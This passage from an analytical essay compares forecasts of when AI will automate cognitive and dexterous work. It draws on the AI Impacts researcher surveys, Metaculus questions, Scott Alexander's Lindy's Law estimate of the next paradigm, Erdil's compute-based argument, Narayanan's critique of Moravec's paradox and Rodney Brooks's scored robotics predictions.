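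The much larger 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks and got around 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents now expected laundry folding within ten years. They still expected machines to do electrical work before research mathematics, giving 17 years for installing the wiring in a new home, 22 for proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish and 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. They gave 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper.

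These dates are not very consistent with each other. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But their dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 2047 date is also earlier than the 2050 date for solving famous open problems, though respondents might not count an unsolved problem as a task that human workers do.

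### Tasks and occupations

The surveys also asked about full automation in two ways. Most respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
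|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, when the answers were already more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, only about 10% of the people invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents. The 2022 survey's date for all tasks was 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), but later data cleaning moved it to 2060.

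An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

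If physical work explained the whole difference, the 2024 answers would imply a gap of 56 years between mental and embodied work. But another part of the 2023 survey counts against this explanation. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which includes surgeons, had 56, management 49, and the arts and media 39. Construction and repair, which presumably includes plumbers and electricians, wasn't in the top five. Respondents would be unlikely to give these answers if they thought physical skill was the main obstacle.

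Even the form of the question changed the dates a lot. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks within 17 years. Those asked to name a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

The occupation dates depend on the curve-fitting too. If a respondent gives full automation a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 40% within 50 years, their 50% date is more than 50 years away. The question didn't ask about any date that late, so the 50% date comes from the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that it takes judgement calls both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting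 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

Respondents agreed much more closely about the near future. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. For truck driving, the two groups' estimates differed by about five months.

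### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them later. Two of its questions look at first like the argument's second and third stages, language and embodied experience. In a copy of its question list from 26 July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. For the "first general AI system", which must also show some physical skill, the median was a little over four years later, in October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

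Both questions ask about a single system, but physical skill is only one of several differences between them:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A short typed Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Sentences with ambiguous pronouns; school-leaving mathematics, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Exam questions in 57 subjects |
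| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems right at the first attempt |
| Learning a game | All 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical skill | None | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions |

The difference between the median dates for two events can differ from the median gap between them. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Weakly general AI arrives in 2027 and general AI in 2028 in the first, in 2031 and 2032 in the second, and in 2028 and 2040 in the third. The median dates are 2028 and 2032, four years apart, but the median gap is one year, because the three gaps are one, one and twelve years. To forecast the gap, Metaculus would have to ask people how long after the first event they expect the second. The two existing questions may also have been answered by partly different people.

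Some of the criteria probably make the difference in dates smaller than the real gap. A model that has read much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten school mathematics exams, so the 2028 date may depend more on proving that a system qualifies than on what it can do. The physical requirement is also fairly easy to meet. A robot that builds one model car, once, on a clear table satisfies it, but may still be far from able to do housework. However, if the two-hour Turing test is the last condition a system meets, robots could have the necessary skill well before 2032.

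Four years is also small compared with the disagreement about purely digital work. In spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

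### Predicting the wait from the age of the last paradigm

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In the poll, 52.4% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 19 people must have given both answers, and they apparently expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks.

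In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long a missing breakthrough would take. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote in 2026, so his central guess is that the next advance of that size will take nine more years.

A simple model gives the full range of probabilities. Let *a* be the paradigm's present age and *T* the total time before another replaces it. If we are looking at a random moment in its reign, the fraction already over, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next paradigm arrives within *t* years if *T* is at most *a* + *t*, which means that this fraction is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is:

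1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9, the chance of a new paradigm is 25% within three years (3/12) and 50% within nine (9/18). It reaches 75% only after 27 years and 90% after 81, and the average wait is infinite. If the missing advance is as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, then *a* is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should allow a 25% chance that the necessary paradigm arrives within three to five years, about as soon as the optimists expect success without one.

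Like the disputed step, this argument assumes that the next gap will resemble earlier ones. The formula depends only on the paradigm's age, not on anything about the unsolved problem. Alexander's own list of landmarks has 43 years between the multilayer perceptron, an early type of neural network that he dates to 1967, and modern deep learning. A forecaster who used the formula in 1976 would have given the next landmark a 25% chance by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. One who used it every year would have predicted dates that were too early until the late 1980s and too late after that. Those errors balance over the whole gap, whatever its length, so the formula can be right on average without indicating whether 2026 is near the start or the end of a gap.

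The answer also depends on what counts as the last paradigm. Alexander's list ends in 2024 with models that reason at length before answering. The formula gives a 50% chance of another advance within two years if it starts from those models, and within 59 years if it starts from the multilayer perceptron. Alexander would let the sceptics choose the starting point. Yann LeCun, as Alexander describes him, thinks the first general systems may use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. But choosing a starting point means judging how big the missing idea is, which nobody knows.

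Even if a new paradigm arrives, it might not be the one robots need. If there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years, and a one-in-three chance that it suits physical learning, the chance of both is about 8%.

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that researchers find the easy ideas first. He replies that a growing field also has more people looking, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI research has grown exceptionally fast and that AI systems will soon do some of it, so he treats the formula as an upper limit on the wait. The second objection is that a new idea takes years to exploit, as the transformer did in the five years before ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time was spent building up computing power, which now exists. This is a good answer for digital work, but it covers only part of the problem for robots.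 They don't lack computing power, and a new method might still have to wait for data on physical movement.

He also argues more broadly that laboratories have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling up the old one still works. If progress stalled, he thinks, they would try the proposals they already have, find one that worked after a few months of confusion and carry on from there. Robotics fits this argument poorly, because robots struggle in kitchens while language models have been improving quickly, and companies with plenty of money and chips have already had several years to try alternatives.

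In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2034. That definition leaves out manual work, so we can't infer from these dates how long the third stage will take.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates the time to a missing algorithm without using the dates of earlier ones. He argues that extrapolating works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent and fails for tasks it can't do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it contained neither programming nor answering questions nor generating images. For tasks still out of reach, Erdil starts from the brain, and his calculation runs roughly as follows:

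1. Developers already match the brain in computing power and, on most tasks, in data, so what they lack is an algorithm as good as the brain's.
2. Evolution found one. The laws of thermodynamics suggest that its search involved less than 10^45 FLOP of useful computation.
3. Developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total. He supposes that the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that figure and 10^45.
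4. Total computation will grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the fifteen remaining, or 20%.
5. He halves this because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. This estimate of the remaining distance still depends heavily on the guess in the third step, but not on the assumption that the distance resembles the last one. Its weakest point for embodied learning is probably the claim about data, because physical manipulation looks like an exception to "most tasks".

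### Whether dexterous work comes last

In his earlier essay on Moravec's paradox, Erdil predicted the order in which AI would automate work, but gave no dates. From his account of what evolution has optimised and where training data is plentiful, he expected machines to take over the abstract parts of research first, along with software engineering, novels, music and digital art. The same reasoning applied to large parts of senior management, though he thought AI would mostly make managers more productive, because data on their work is scarce and there are legal and social reasons to keep people in those posts. He expected jobs that demand dexterity, such as those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, to be automated later. This group didn't include teachers and pharmacists, who work in person but don't need much dexterity.

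The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected nearly the opposite of what Erdil does. In 2016, respondents in each of the three main regions thought machines would replace AI researchers between 34 and 83 years after surgeons. So far Erdil has been closer to right, since machines have advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in folding clothes. Driving is an exception. It demands quick perception and control, yet driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities while most desk jobs still exist. Erdil could reply that driving tolerates small errors of movement and that cars can record huge amounts of data, but then data would explain more of a task's difficulty than evolutionary age does.

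Arvind Narayanan would reject any order of difficulty derived from Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that the paradox has no predictive power, and he directs his warning about "false comfort" at people who use it to argue that robots won't threaten jobs soon. He thinks a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow, and he says the same about machine reasoning, a field where he is a sceptic.

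Narayanan and Erdil disagree less than this suggests. Erdil also thinks that what robots can't do today is poor evidence about what they will do in ten years, and predicting that dexterous work will be automated last doesn't rule out its being automated soon. They differ on whether anything useful can be said in advance. Narayanan's warning is correct, but it has no probability attached, so no result could count against it and it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 2030 and 2050. Narayanan thinks this matters little because new technology spreads slowly. Electric power, for example, took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Governments would therefore have time to prepare after a breakthrough, although he says they often waste it.

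In January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI and space travel, which he has scored every New Year since. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He expected a robot that could navigate almost any American home to appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026 and as an affordable product no earlier than 2035. A robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would come no earlier than 2028. In January 2026, he added that robots in actual use would still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036. He also expects AI to change the tasks in white-collar and blue-collar jobs without eliminating the jobs.

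His record so far is respectable. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and in 2023 he judged that language models had fulfilled the prediction. But his predictions about hands have hardly been tested. He claimed that dexterous hands won't arrive before 2030, which only an early arrival could have refuted by now. His claim that they will arrive by 2040 is riskier, because slow progress would refute it. If language is dated to GPT-4's release in 2023, his range puts dexterous hands 7 to 17 years after it. The Metaculus median puts a system that can build a model car about nine years after GPT-4.
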